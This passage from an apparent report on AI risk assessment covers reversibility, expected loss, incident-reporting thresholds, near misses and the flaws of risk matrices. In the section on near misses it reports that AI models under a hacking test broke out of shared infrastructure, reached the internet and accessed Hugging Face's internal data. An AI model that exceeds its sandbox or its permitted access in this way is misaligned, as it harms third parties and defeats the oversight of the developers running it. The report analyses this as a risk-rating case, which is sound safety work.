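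The calculation above partly addresses this, because it already counts a year of lost benefits against waiting. If those benefits are worth $15 million a year instead of $10 million, the expected value is $16 million for publishing now and $12 million for waiting. Irreversibility still counts in favour of waiting, but the lost benefits now outweigh it. Developers can also often take a middle course, such as a limited trial or access through their own servers, which delivers some of the benefits early and still allows them to stop. Those who object to delay and those who fear irreversible harm both have reason to prefer this. It fails when a trial is itself dangerous, or when a competitor publishes something equivalent in the meantime.

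Extinction is permanent, whereas a society that has been too cautious can change its mind, although it can't bring back the people who died during the delay. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that, for a utilitarian who counts all future people, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying humanity's expansion into space by more than 10 million years. The estimate depends heavily on counting future people. Someone who cares only about people now alive would accept far less delay, since those people will all be dead within about a century. A permanent delay would not be safe even on Bostrom's view, because he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

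### Permanent loss

Existential catastrophe is the irreversible extreme of this scale. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines it, much as Bostrom does, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Besides extinction, this covers a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a regime that takes control of the world and never loses it. Both leave people alive, perhaps billions of them, but they are grouped with extinction because humanity can never escape them.

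The number of deaths is a poor guide to whether a disaster is existential, because what matters is permanence. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more, but the survivors of the first could rebuild, and their descendants might live on for a very long time. Parfit's view, like the corner cell of Bostrom's grid, depends on counting those descendants.

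Ord concludes that every precaution against an existential catastrophe has to come from foresight. People usually manage dangers by trial and error. After an aircraft crashes, for example, investigators find the cause and engineers change the design. Nobody can do this after an existential catastrophe. This also affects the value of waiting, because the only learning available for an existential risk is the kind the developer in the example got from tests, before any damage occurred.

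An assessor can confirm deaths, but can only predict that humanity will never recover from a collapse or a seizure of power. Rulers have thought their empires eternal and been wrong. Ord allows for this uncertainty by including cases in which a remote chance of recovery remains, though he leaves the threshold vague. Rating a global dictatorship run with AI as "irreversible" therefore involves a judgement of probability. The assessor would do well to write it down, since a regime with a 5% chance of lasting forever needs a different rating from one with a 95% chance.

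### The four cases

All four meanings apply to extinction, case D. Nobody can restore the dead at any cost, nobody is left to pay or receive compensation, and no time remains to act.

The pandemic in case C needs two ratings here, as it did on Bostrom's grid. The harm is irreversible for the dead and for some survivors with lasting illness, but reversible at a cost for schools, trade and government. There are two chances to stop the pandemic. The first is lost when somebody obtains usable instructions for making the pathogen, because nobody can make that person forget them. The second is lost when the outbreak becomes too large to contain, possibly within weeks.

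Of the four harms, the fraud in case B is the most reversible financially, but how much the victim recovers depends on the law. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people tricked by criminals into making a domestic bank transfer, if they claim within 13 months. That would cover the full $10,000 in case B. In a country without such a rule, the same victim might get nothing. Even a full refund shifts the loss to the bank and leaves the criminal with the money. It also does not restore a pensioner's lost trust in people on the telephone.

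The harm from the biased filter in case A is harder to undo than it looks, even though an employer can pay each applicant $2,000 or offer the job after all. Someone who misses a first job has less experience to show at the next application, and a program trained on past hiring decisions may mark them down again for the gap. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012) that Canadian graduates who entered the labour market in a recession earned less for about ten years than those who entered in better times. One rejection will usually do less damage, because a recession reduces openings at many employers at once, but a filter that many employers share could come closer.

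If the $2,000 is only the first year's loss, the total depends on how quickly the applicant's pay catches up. A gap that shrinks evenly to nothing over ten years adds up to $11,000 per person, or $220 million for the 20,000 applicants. A gap that never shrinks adds up to $80,000 over a forty-year career, or $1.6 billion, more than half the annual loss from the fraud. These totals are illustrations, and the figure for case A remains $40 million, but they show how much a rating of "reversible" depends on somebody discovering the error early. A court that rules within a few months can order the employer to hire the applicant, who then loses little. After fifteen years, it can award her the missing pay but cannot give her the experience she would have gained in the job.

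## How likely, how often, and over what period

The filter in case A wrongly rejects about 20,000 applicants every year, so an assessor can describe its harm by a frequency. A pandemic started with the help of AI would be the first of its kind, so for case C an assessor can give only the probability that it happens once. An assessor can compare the two by calculating the expected loss per year from each. For a rare event, this is the probability of the event in a year multiplied by the loss it would cause. For a recurring harm, it is the number of cases in a year multiplied by the average loss per case.

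| Case | Frequency or probability in a year | Expected loss per year | Most likely loss in any one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Biased filter | 20,000 rejections | $40 million | $40 million |
| B. Fraud | 300,000 victims | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| C. Pandemic | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 deaths | None |
| D. Extinction | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 deaths | None |

Extinction has 160 times the expected deaths of the pandemic, but this figure depends on a probability that nobody can measure directly. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 10,000, its expected deaths fall to 800 and the pandemic ranks first. Their expected deaths are equal when the chance of extinction is 1 in 1.6 million. The ranking of the filter and the fraud is much more reliable, because an assessor would have to overstate the fraud by a factor of 75 to get it wrong.

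Expected loss is an average, and for rare events it does not match the loss in any actual year. An insurer that covers the fraud in case B can set aside $3 billion and expect to pay out about that much. A health ministry that prepared for 5,000 pandemic deaths every year would prepare for too many in 999 years out of 1,000 and for far too few in the remaining year. This problem is separate from the ethical question of whether a tiny probability of an enormous loss should outweigh everything else.

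Bank regulators look at bad years as well as averages. Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital, required a bank's internal risk model to cover every year except the worst one in a thousand (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*). If an assessor applied that cut-off to the invented cases, the pandemic would lie exactly on it, and extinction, at 1 in 10,000, would lie beyond it and count as zero. The cut-off makes sense for banks because supervisors can wind up a bank after a worse year, but it does not make sense for humanity.

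### One year or one century

A probability means little unless we know the period it covers. If the yearly chance *p* stays constant, the chance of at least one event in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*. The 0.1% a year in case C is therefore about 1% over ten years and 9.5% over a century. The forecasters mentioned earlier gave human extinction from AI a chance of roughly 3% this century. Spread evenly over 75 years, that is about 0.04% a year, or four times the 0.01% a year in case D. Comparing the 3% directly with the 0.01% would give a ratio of 300, because the two figures cover different periods.

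An even spread is doubtful for a technology that changes quickly. The same 3% could consist of 0.3% a year for ten years and almost nothing afterwards, for example if it becomes clear within that time whether people can control the most dangerous systems. The risk in each of those ten years would then be more than seven times the 0.04% average.

In its *National Risk Register* (2023), the British government rated the likelihood of malicious risks, such as terrorism, over two years and of non-malicious risks, such as floods, over five. The same likelihood rating for an attack and a flood therefore doesn't mean that they are equally likely in the next year.

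When probability is rated in levels, a longer period raises the ratings of rare harms relative to common ones. The fraud in case B is already at the top level, "almost certain", over one year, whereas the pandemic may rise a level or two over a century. Comparing expected losses avoids this problem if the assessor uses the same period for both harms, rather than comparing one year of fraud with a century of pandemic risk. Moving from a year to a century multiplies the fraud's total by 100 and the pandemic's expected deaths by nearly as much.

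### What counts as one harm

The result also depends on whether the assessor rates an incident, a system or a whole category of risk. The table applies several of these units of assessment to the filter, using an invented number of similar filters.

| Unit rated | Loss |
|---|---|
| One wrongly rejected applicant | $2,000 |
| One filter for one year | $40 million |
| One filter for ten years | $400 million |
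| 500 such filters for ten years | $200 billion |

The last row is twice the $100 billion threshold that Saeri and colleagues set for a catastrophic economic harm. Every row is correct, but each suits a different decision. A tribunal hears one applicant's claim, a buyer chooses one filter, and a legislature decides whether to regulate all such filters. Comparisons are misleading when the assessor rates an everyday harm by the incident and a catastrophic harm as a category, because this difference in units makes the everyday harm look trivial.

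The probability of a rare harm also depends on whether the rating covers one model or all AI systems. Case C covers a pandemic started with the help of any AI system. If 100 models contribute equally to the risk, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of helping to start one in a given year, which amounts to 50 expected deaths. All 100 developers could correctly rate their own model's risk as remote while the total was still 5,000 expected deaths a year, so someone also has to rate the combined risk.

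Editors of incident databases face the same choice. Gomez and colleagues point out that the same facts can appear as "one serious incident or ten thousand minor ones", depending on how editors group them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, generally keeps one entry for each distinct failure and lists notable further cases as variants. This is a sensible way to catalogue failures, but the number of entries in a year doesn't measure how many people were harmed.

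### Thresholds, and harms that never cross them

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents have to set a threshold for which incidents are serious enough to report. Gomez and colleagues compared several such thresholds and proposed eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response.

| Rule | Main thresholds |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025), definition of catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
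| EU AI Act, definition of a serious incident | Any death; "serious" harm to health, property or the environment, with no figure for "serious"; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights |
| EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), for computer failures at financial firms | Disruption of a critical service, with limits such as 10% of clients or 100,000 clients, 24 hours, two member states, or €100,000 |
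| Proposal by Gomez and colleagues | The top two of five severity levels for any one kind of harm, with other routes for spread, permanence and certain dangerous events |

California's figures are easy to apply, but a wide range of harm falls below them. Gomez and colleagues describe a data breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users and still falls below both limits. The EU AI Act, by contrast, is hard to apply. A developer can't tell from its own records when harm to somebody's health becomes "serious". To detect breaches of fundamental rights, it would first have to list every relevant duty and decide what a breach of each looks like in its data. The financial rules avoid both problems by setting moderate limits on several things that a bank can count.

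A harm that accumulates slowly may never cross any limit, because there is no single event to measure. Gomez and colleagues call such harms standing conditions. In one of their examples, OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This figure doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT had made worse, since some people in any large population are ill. But if it does make some worse, it could do so without any single conversation being serious enough to report.

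Grouping related cases is one remedy. Under DORA, a financial firm must add up incidents that share a root cause over six months. Gomez and colleagues propose windows of roughly 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on the type of shared cause. Windows this short miss slow patterns. A medical program that injured one patient every four months would injure 30 people in ten years without ever forming a cluster.

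The severity scale can fail even after grouping. Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents, and five qualified for an international response. These included the case of the half-million users and the sexual deepfakes that people made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Gomez and colleagues are inconsistent about why these two qualified. In one passage they credit the severity test, applied to the combined harm, but in another they say that neither case reached the second-highest level for any kind of harm and that both qualified because they crossed borders. If the second account is right, two of the broadest harms in the sample did not count as severe on the proposed scale.

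For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues recommend copying how banks monitor fraud, which is also ongoing. A bank sets a normal level of losses and raises an alarm when losses exceed it by more than an agreed amount. Case B has about 25,000 victims a month, so a regulator with a 20% tolerance would act above 30,000. This method detects sudden changes well, but a steady 25,000 victims a month would never set off the alarm. If the regulator also reset the normal level every month, the number of victims could grow by 1% a month, or 82% over five years, without setting it off. Expected loss per year avoids both problems because it measures the existing harm as well as any increase.

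### Harm done and harm that could have followed

Some events cause little harm but come close to causing much more. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe harm as developing in stages. A hazard, such as a flaw in a system, becomes a dangerous situation once the system comes into contact with the outside world. An event that could then have caused harm but did not is a near miss, and one that caused harm is a harm event.

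A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, was both a harm event and a near miss. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI, the models exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained access to the internet and entered other organisations' systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were trying to pass the test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

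The known harm to Hugging Face was limited. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data, but it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. If the intrusion had led to a hidden change in a popular model, the harm might have reached thousands of firms that downloaded it.

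It is better to record the harm this event did and, separately, the worst plausible outcome with the chance that it would have followed. An assessor who records only the harm done will give the event a low rating and learn little from it, while recording only the worst imaginable outcome would give almost every intrusion the highest rating. If one in 200 such break-ins led to $2 billion of damage, each would represent $10 million of expected harm, including the 199 that did not lead to that damage.

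Aviation authorities already take account of accidents that nearly happened. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation defines a serious incident as one with a high probability of an accident, and states that it differs from an accident only in its result. Under the European Risk Classification Scheme, which the European Commission adopted in 2020, assessors rate how bad the most likely kind of accident would have been and how close the event came to it. An event in which two aircraft pass within metres of each other can therefore receive a high rating even if everyone lands safely.

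The nuclear industry rates near misses by how much protection was left. Its International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale has seven levels, and an event that releases no radiation can reach level 3 if almost nothing stood between it and an accident. In 2002, for example, inspectors at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio found that acid had eaten through most of the steel in part of the reactor's lid. The event was rated level 3 even though nothing had leaked into the surroundings. Near misses can't go above that level, so the higher levels are reserved for accidents such as Chernobyl. The scale is for informing the public, and a country's duty to notify other countries depends on whether radiation could cross a border.

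The nuclear method would judge the Hugging Face case mainly by what prevented the tampering. If a security barrier stopped the models, the system worked. If the models left the public files alone only because the files were no use for the test, nothing protected the files, and models with another task might have altered them. Gomez and colleagues would issue an alert for a near miss that could have been severe and could recur elsewhere, but they admit that their criteria don't yet distinguish a working control from good luck.

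Near misses also help to estimate frequency, because they show how often the conditions for a disaster arise. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, and the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. But an estimate based on near misses applies only to the conditions in which they occurred. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's ordinary settings. This is OpenAI's own measurement, but it suggests that a probability measured in the laboratory could be a hundred times too high for ChatGPT.

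People report near misses more readily when they don't expect punishment. Annex 13 therefore says that investigators should aim to prevent accidents, not assign blame, and Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems manage to serve both learning and accountability. Neither California nor the European Union requires AI developers to report near misses as such. Most incidents reportable under California's SB 53 involve death or injury. If no one was killed or injured, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would apparently be reportable only if the models had deceived their developer to get round its controls, outside a test meant to provoke such deception, and in a way that greatly increased the risk of catastrophe.

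### Harm that remains

When an incident first comes to light, nobody may know how much of the harm will be permanent. Gomez and colleagues express the permanent part as a number *D*, from 0 if everything can return to its earlier state to 1 if nothing can. They ask in turn whether anyone can stop the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state and restore society. If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 for every later step. For the first decision, they use the highest value that the early evidence allows, and lower it as more becomes known. They do this to keep options open, because a low rating on the first day may end the response too soon.

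When full restoration is impractical, the authorities agree on an acceptable state, and *D* measures the damage that remains once they reach it. Similarly, polluted land may be made safe enough for a car park but not for houses. International help is then needed if the remaining damage seriously affects other countries.

*D* also appears in an outline formula for total damage, which multiplies the cost per victim by the number of victims and by *D*, then adds the cost of reaching the new normal. If police recovered 60% of the money in case B, *D* would be 0.4 and the first part would come to $1.2 billion. If they recovered all of it after a year, *D* would be 0, and a pensioner who couldn't pay for heating that year would add nothing to this part of the total. The formula therefore can't replace a severity rating. Gomez and colleagues use only the worst-case value of *D* for early decisions.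 That value shouldn't be compared with average losses, because using the worst case for one harm and the average for another exaggerates the first harm relative to the second.

### Probability without a track record

Past frequency is little help in estimating the probability of events that have never happened. As a rule of thumb, if an event has not occurred in *n* years and its yearly probability has stayed constant, statisticians can be 95% confident that this probability is below about 3/*n*. To support the 0.1% figure in case C, they would need 3,000 years without an AI-assisted pandemic, but capable chatbots have existed for only a few years. For extinction, even a long record would be misleading, because nobody would be alive to observe a record that included it.

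An assessor can instead divide the event into steps. Suppose ten groups a year seriously try to start a pandemic with the help of AI. Of these, 10% obtain usable instructions, 1% of those produce the pathogen, and 10% of those who produce it cause a pandemic. Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.001 pandemics a year, as in case C. Others can then criticize each step separately, and tests can inform some of the steps. But errors also multiply, so if each of the three percentages is too low by a factor of three, the true figure is 27 times higher.

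With this much uncertainty, an exact figure gives a false impression of precision. Many assessors therefore use bands that each cover a factor of ten, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, as engineers also do in risk matrices. Experts can agree on a band more easily than on a number. However, two risks in the same band may differ almost tenfold in probability.

Giving a range of several bands is even more honest, but the highest value can dominate the average. Suppose an assessor thinks the yearly chance of extinction is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. The middle value gives 80,000 expected deaths a year. The average of the five probabilities is about 1 in 4,500, which gives 1.8 million. Nearly all of this comes from the highest value, so the expected loss depends mainly on whether the assessor is right to take that value seriously.

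The risk researcher Terje Aven recommends a separate rating for the strength of the knowledge behind each probability. Under criteria he developed with Roger Flage, knowledge is weak if the assumptions are strong simplifications, reliable data are lacking, experts disagree, or the process is too poorly understood to model. Strong knowledge requires reasonable assumptions, plenty of reliable data, broad expert agreement and a well-understood process. An assessor would probably rate the knowledge about ordinary fraud as medium or strong, and the knowledge about extinction as weak on every criterion.

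A weak rating means the true probability may be higher or lower than the estimate, not that it is low. In *Practical Implications of the New Risk Perspectives* (2013), Aven argued that a low calculated probability should carry little weight as a reason for accepting a risk if the knowledge behind it is weak. This guards against complacency, but a regulator still has to decide how much to spend. Some would respond to weak knowledge with caution, while others would spend the money where they can see results. The second response can perpetuate itself, because the evidence on a risk stays weak if nobody pays to study it.

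Everyday harms are sometimes poorly measured too. American aviation authorities can use collision reports to reasonably estimate how often aircraft hit birds and other animals, because a study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of collisions with commercial aircraft are reported. Nobody knows what share of AI harms is reported. Gomez and colleagues note that reports of AI discrimination fell in 2025, with no evidence that discrimination itself had become rarer. Rejected applicants seldom learn that software was the reason, so the 20,000 rejections in case A would be hard to count in real life.

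Even so, the errors differ greatly in size. If the count of fraud victims could be off by 20% in either direction, the loss in case B is between $2.4 billion and $3.6 billion. Expected deaths in case D range from 800 to 8 million across the five probabilities of extinction. A regulator can still compare C and D by asking whether extinction is more likely than the break-even figure of 1 in 1.6 million, which is easier than estimating its exact probability. Four of the five probabilities are above that figure. But if the estimate for the pandemic is 27 times too low, the break-even figure rises to about 1 in 59,000, and only two of the five are above it.

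## Risk matrices from safety engineering

A risk matrix assigns a priority to each combination of severity and probability levels. The armed forces and many industries have long used these tables to decide which faults to fix first, and some researchers now apply them to AI.

### The military standard

The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, helped to spread the method. The current version, revision E, dates from 2012 and was first amended in September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still refers to revision E in a safety supplement from May 2026. Slides from 2024 for NDIA, an American defence-industry association, report 62 gaps in the standard and describe how the Air Force would prepare a revision F. Hazards from autonomy and AI must go through the same process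 as any others, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, an online guide to defence procurement.

For each hazard, an assessor chooses a severity category and a probability level, then looks up the priority. This is the matrix from the 2012 text, with the main conditions for each category and level.

| Probability | 1. Catastrophic: a death, permanent total disability, or a loss of $10 million or more | 2. Critical: permanent partial disability, three people in hospital, or $1 million or more | 3. Marginal: an injury that costs a day's work, or $100,000 or more | 4. Negligible: anything less |
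|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent: 10% or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B. Probable: 1% to 10% | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C. Occasional: 0.1% to 1% | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D. Remote: 1 in a million to 0.1% | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E. Improbable: below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The percentages are an example from an appendix. The mandatory part of the standard describes most levels in words, such as "will occur several times in the life of an item", though it recommends figures where good data exist. Each programme chooses what the probability refers to, such as one missile firing, one flight hour or the whole life of a vehicle, and this choice can change the priority. If one launch in 2,000 ends in a fatal explosion, the accident is Remote per launch and its priority is Serious. Over a campaign of 100 launches, the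 chance of such an accident is about 5%, which is Probable, and the priority is High.

Suppose engineers are designing a driverless supply truck that could crush a worker, and they estimate the chance at 0.5% over the truck's life. The severity is Catastrophic and the probability is Occasional, which gives the code 1C and a High priority. Under the standard, they should remove the hazard if they can. If they can't, they should try, in order, a change to the design, a safety device, a warning device, and signs, training or protective clothing. A sensor that stops the truck might cut the chance to 0.02%, which is Remote, and lower the priority to Serious. For hazards in the top two severity categories, the Department of Defense advises against relying on signs and training alone. A sixth probability level, "Eliminated", applies only when the hazard no longer exists, so it can't be reached through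 training.

Somebody then has to accept the remaining risk before the truck goes near any workers. Under the 2015 policy quoted in slides from NDIA (2015), a service's most senior procurement executive had to approve a High risk, and the executive in charge of a group of programmes had to approve a Serious one. The programme's manager could accept Medium and Low risks. The standard also requires a representative of the future users to agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. In the truck example, the sensor therefore moves the decision one level down the hierarchy. Much of the matrix's practical value comes from this rule about who can accept a risk, which doesn't depend on ranking every hazard exactly.

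For software, the standard has assessors first combine the severity category with how much control the software has, from fully autonomous to none, instead of with likelihood. The result determines how much analysis and testing the software needs. A program that steers the truck by itself and could kill someone would get the most rigorous testing even if its developers thought an accident very unlikely.

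### The risk priority number

Manufacturers often use a related method called failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). An engineer lists the ways each part can fail and rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection rating means the failure is hard to catch before it does harm. Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000.

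A cracked brake hose might get 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 7 for detection, which are multiplied to give a risk priority number of 126. A rattling door panel might get 2, 8 and 8, which gives 128, and would rank above the brake hose. Many engineers distrust the number for this reason. In 2019, the American and German car industries' joint handbook replaced it with a lookup table that gives severity the most weight.

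Detection is still a useful addition, because a matrix with only severity and probability leaves it out. For example, the biased filter in case A can do damage for years because its victims can't detect the harm. A team could record how hard a harm is to notice as a separate rating, without multiplying it by the others.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues included FMEA in the AI auditing procedure they proposed in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). Khlaaf (2023) argues that this was a poor choice in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper from the security firm Trail of Bits that appeared as a preprint only in June 2026. FMEA assumes that parts break at random and at rates engineers can measure. Software fails because of how people designed it, and it fails in the same way whenever the same conditions recur. In case A, the filter repeats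 the discrimination in the hiring decisions it learned from, even though no part of it has broken. The fault lies in the whole system and the way people use it. An auditor could still use FMEA's worksheets to think of things that might go wrong, but would have little evidence for the occurrence ratings.

### Discrimination as a "Critical" hazard

Khlaaf recommends the military standard as a better starting point because it covers whole systems and the people who operate them. She adapts its severity categories as follows, without the original dollar amounts.

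| Category | Main conditions for AI systems |
|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, "direct harm", or a significant loss of systems or assets |
| 2. Critical | Incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm; an error with serious consequences for many people |
| 3. Major | Injury, or an error with serious consequences for a few people |
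| 4. Minor | Injury or error without long-term harm |

Some discrimination thus belongs in the second-highest category, along with serious but reversible environmental damage. The biased filter qualifies because it makes a serious error about many people, and it may also qualify on a second ground if the rejections damage applicants' health. Under the original anchors, the filter was either Catastrophic or Negligible, depending on whether the assessor added up the applicants' losses. The revised anchors resolve this by including breadth in the severity category.

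One of Khlaaf's examples is a language model whose answers favour some groups over others. She rates the severity Critical and the probability Occasional, which gives 2C, or Serious in the military matrix. But her Occasional band runs from 0.1% to 10%, while the band in the military example stops at 1%. If the true probability is 5%, the military bands would make the rating 2B, which is High. A matrix's codes are therefore reliable only when used with its own definitions.

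A second example is a skin cancer detection program that misses more cases on darker skin because too few of its training images showed it. Khlaaf's template rates this 2B. Since a missed cancer can kill, an assessor could argue for 1B. The priority is High either way, so the disagreement wouldn't matter much here, although it would if the probability were lower.

The greater difficulty is the probability axis. Khlaaf leaves the estimation of probabilities to future research, since developers decide how a model learns but not what it learns, and so can't infer its failure rate from its design. To narrow the problem, she has the assessor first describe the system's operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which people will use it. For the filter, this would include the kind of job, the people involved (applicants and recruiters) and the protected characteristics at stake, such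 as ethnicity or age. Aviation authorities similarly certify a particular design of aircraft instead of aircraft in general. The approach suits hiring software well but helps less with the pandemic in case C, which could begin with any capable model and with a use that no developer intended.

### One death and extinction

The adapted categories have the same ceiling as the originals. A single death is Catastrophic, and so is human extinction.

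In the military matrix, with one year as the period, the hiring filter and the fraud are both Catastrophic and Frequent, so their risk is High. The pandemic, at 1 in 1,000, is just probable enough to count as Occasional and is also High. Extinction, at 1 in 10,000, is Remote and therefore Serious. It ranks below the hiring filter, and under the 2015 policy a less senior official could have accepted it. If its probability were 1 in 2 million, it would be Medium and the programme manager could have accepted it alone, although the expected loss would still be 4,000 deaths a year.

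The Department of Defense standard is for machines whose worst accident has a natural limit. A truck accident might kill a handful of people and a large aircraft crash a few hundred, so putting every fatal accident in one category causes few problems. For AI, the same category covers everything from one death to 8 billion. That range spans a factor of 8 billion, compared with a factor of 1 million for the whole probability axis, which runs from 1 in a million to certainty.

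Aviation has a milder version of the problem. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk-management software, points out that in an example from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a risk that could kill one or two people shares the top level with mass casualties and the loss of an aircraft. More levels at the top would help, and people who build severity scales for AI have added them. But even a matrix with a suitable top level can rank risks in the wrong order.

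### How the smaller risk comes first

Suppose a matrix puts losses from $100 million to $10 billion in one severity band and has a boundary between two probability bands at 10%. One risk is a 9% chance of losing $9 billion, and another is an 11% chance of losing $110 million.

| Risk | Severity band | Probability band | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% chance of losing $9 billion | $100 million to $10 billion | Below 10% | $810 million |
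| 11% chance of losing $110 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Above 10% | $12.1 million |

Both losses are in the same band, so the two risks differ in the matrix only because 11% is above the probability boundary and 9% is below it. If the cells have different priorities, the smaller risk ranks first, even though the larger risk's expected loss is 67 times as high.

The military matrix has pairs like this too. It rates a 50% chance of losing $900,000 as Serious and a 1% chance of losing $1 million as High, though the expected losses are $450,000 and $10,000. A special aversion to large losses hardly justifies ranking the second risk higher, because $1 million is only slightly more than $900,000.

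The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined these errors mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He called the loss of information inside a band "range compression". As a result, he found, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. The remaining pairs include those it ranks wrongly and the many for which it gives no clear order. If two risks are both rated High, for example, the matrix can't help an official with money to address only one of them.

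Cox then proposed three conditions that a matrix would need to meet to agree, at least roughly, with expected loss. They apply to a matrix in which red marks the highest priority and green the lowest.

Under weak consistency, every red risk must have a higher expected loss than every green one, so red and green cells can never share an edge and a designer has to separate them with cells of another colour. Suppose a red cell and a green cell met at a probability of 10%, and both covered losses from $1 million to $10 million. An 11% chance of losing $1 million would be red, with an expected loss of $110,000, while a 9% chance of losing $9 million would be green, even though its expected loss is $810,000.

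For financial losses, the military matrix passes this test, because every High risk has an expected loss of at least $10,000 and every Low risk has one below $1,000. But the test doesn't cover the priorities between High and Low. A 2-in-a-million chance of losing $11 million is rated Serious, with an expected loss of $22, while a 0.9% chance of losing $99,000 is rated Low, with an expected loss of $891.

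Betweenness means that a small increase in probability and loss must not move a risk directly from green to red. A matrix with only two colours therefore can't satisfy it. Without this condition, a slight revision of an estimate could turn an unmonitored hazard into an emergency, and an assessor wanting to avoid the extra work would have a strong reason to round down.

*Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009), an Eight to Late blog post about Cox's result, defines consistent colouring as the requirement that risks with the same expected loss should have the same colour as far as possible. A perfect match is impossible because risks with the same expected loss, such as a 10% chance of losing $9 million and a 90% chance of losing $1 million, lie on a curve that cuts through the matrix's rectangular cells. Each cell therefore contains some risks that belong with those in neighbouring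 cells.

Together, the conditions leave the designer little freedom. If both axes start at zero and have an upper limit, as Cox assumed, every cell in the lowest row and the lowest column must be green, and no cell in the next row or column can be red. A three-by-three matrix can therefore have only one red cell, in the corner where both ratings are highest. An assessor who used such a matrix for AI harms would have to give extinction the lowest priority whenever its probability fell in the lowest band.

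Matrices do worst when severe harms are rare and mild harms are common. Suppose a matrix has two bands on each axis, split at a probability of 50% and a loss of $500,000. A risk is Low if it is in the lower band on both axes and Medium if it is in the lower band on only one. A simplified version of one of Cox's examples places three risks on this matrix, with the probability falling as the loss rises.

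| Risk | Priority | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 65% chance of losing $100,000 | Medium | $65,000 |
| 35% chance of losing $400,000 | Low | $140,000 |
| 15% chance of losing $600,000 | Medium | $90,000 |

The matrix gives the largest risk the lowest priority. Tossing a coin to choose between the 35% risk and either of the others would give the right answer half the time, whereas the matrix is wrong each time. Such patterns are quite common (Eight to Late, 2009), and AI risks fit them, with fraud at one end and extinction at the other. It is less clear how much damage the error does in practice. Researchers who compared a matrix with data on infections from blood transfusions, where the worse infections were rarer, confirmed the problem but found that it was limited.

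Cox's other objections concern the ratings assessors enter into the matrix and the conclusions they try to draw from it. Most hazards can cause several losses, so an assessor has to choose which one to rate. Suppose a delivery van has a 1% chance of crashing, and one crash in 100 is fatal while the rest cost $20,000. The typical crash rates as Negligible and Probable, which makes the risk Medium. A fatal crash, with its own probability of 1 in 10,000, rates as Catastrophic and Remote, which makes the risk Serious. Many people mistakenly combine the severity of a fatal crash with the probability of any crash and get High, and nothing in the matrix prevents this.

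Priorities are also a poor guide to spending because they indicate how large a risk is, not how much of it a given sum would remove. If $1 million would prevent $50 million of expected loss from a Serious risk but only $2 million from a High one, the money is better spent on the Serious risk, despite its lower priority.

### Multiplying the level numbers

Many organisations number their levels from 1 to 5 and multiply severity by probability. The risk priority number multiplies three ratings in the same way. The level numbers are only ordinal, meaning they rank the levels without measuring the distance between them, so the product isn't an expected loss, although it looks like one. For example, a risk X with severity 5 and probability 1 scores 5, and a risk Y with severity 2 and probability 3 scores 6, but X could still have the larger expected loss.

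| Numbering | X | Y | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, with 5 the worst | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2 × 3 = 6 | Y, with the higher score |
| 1 to 5, with 1 the worst | 1 × 5 = 5 | 4 × 3 = 12 | X, with the lower score |
| 5 the worst, but top severity level numbered 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 2 × 3 = 6 | X, with the higher score |

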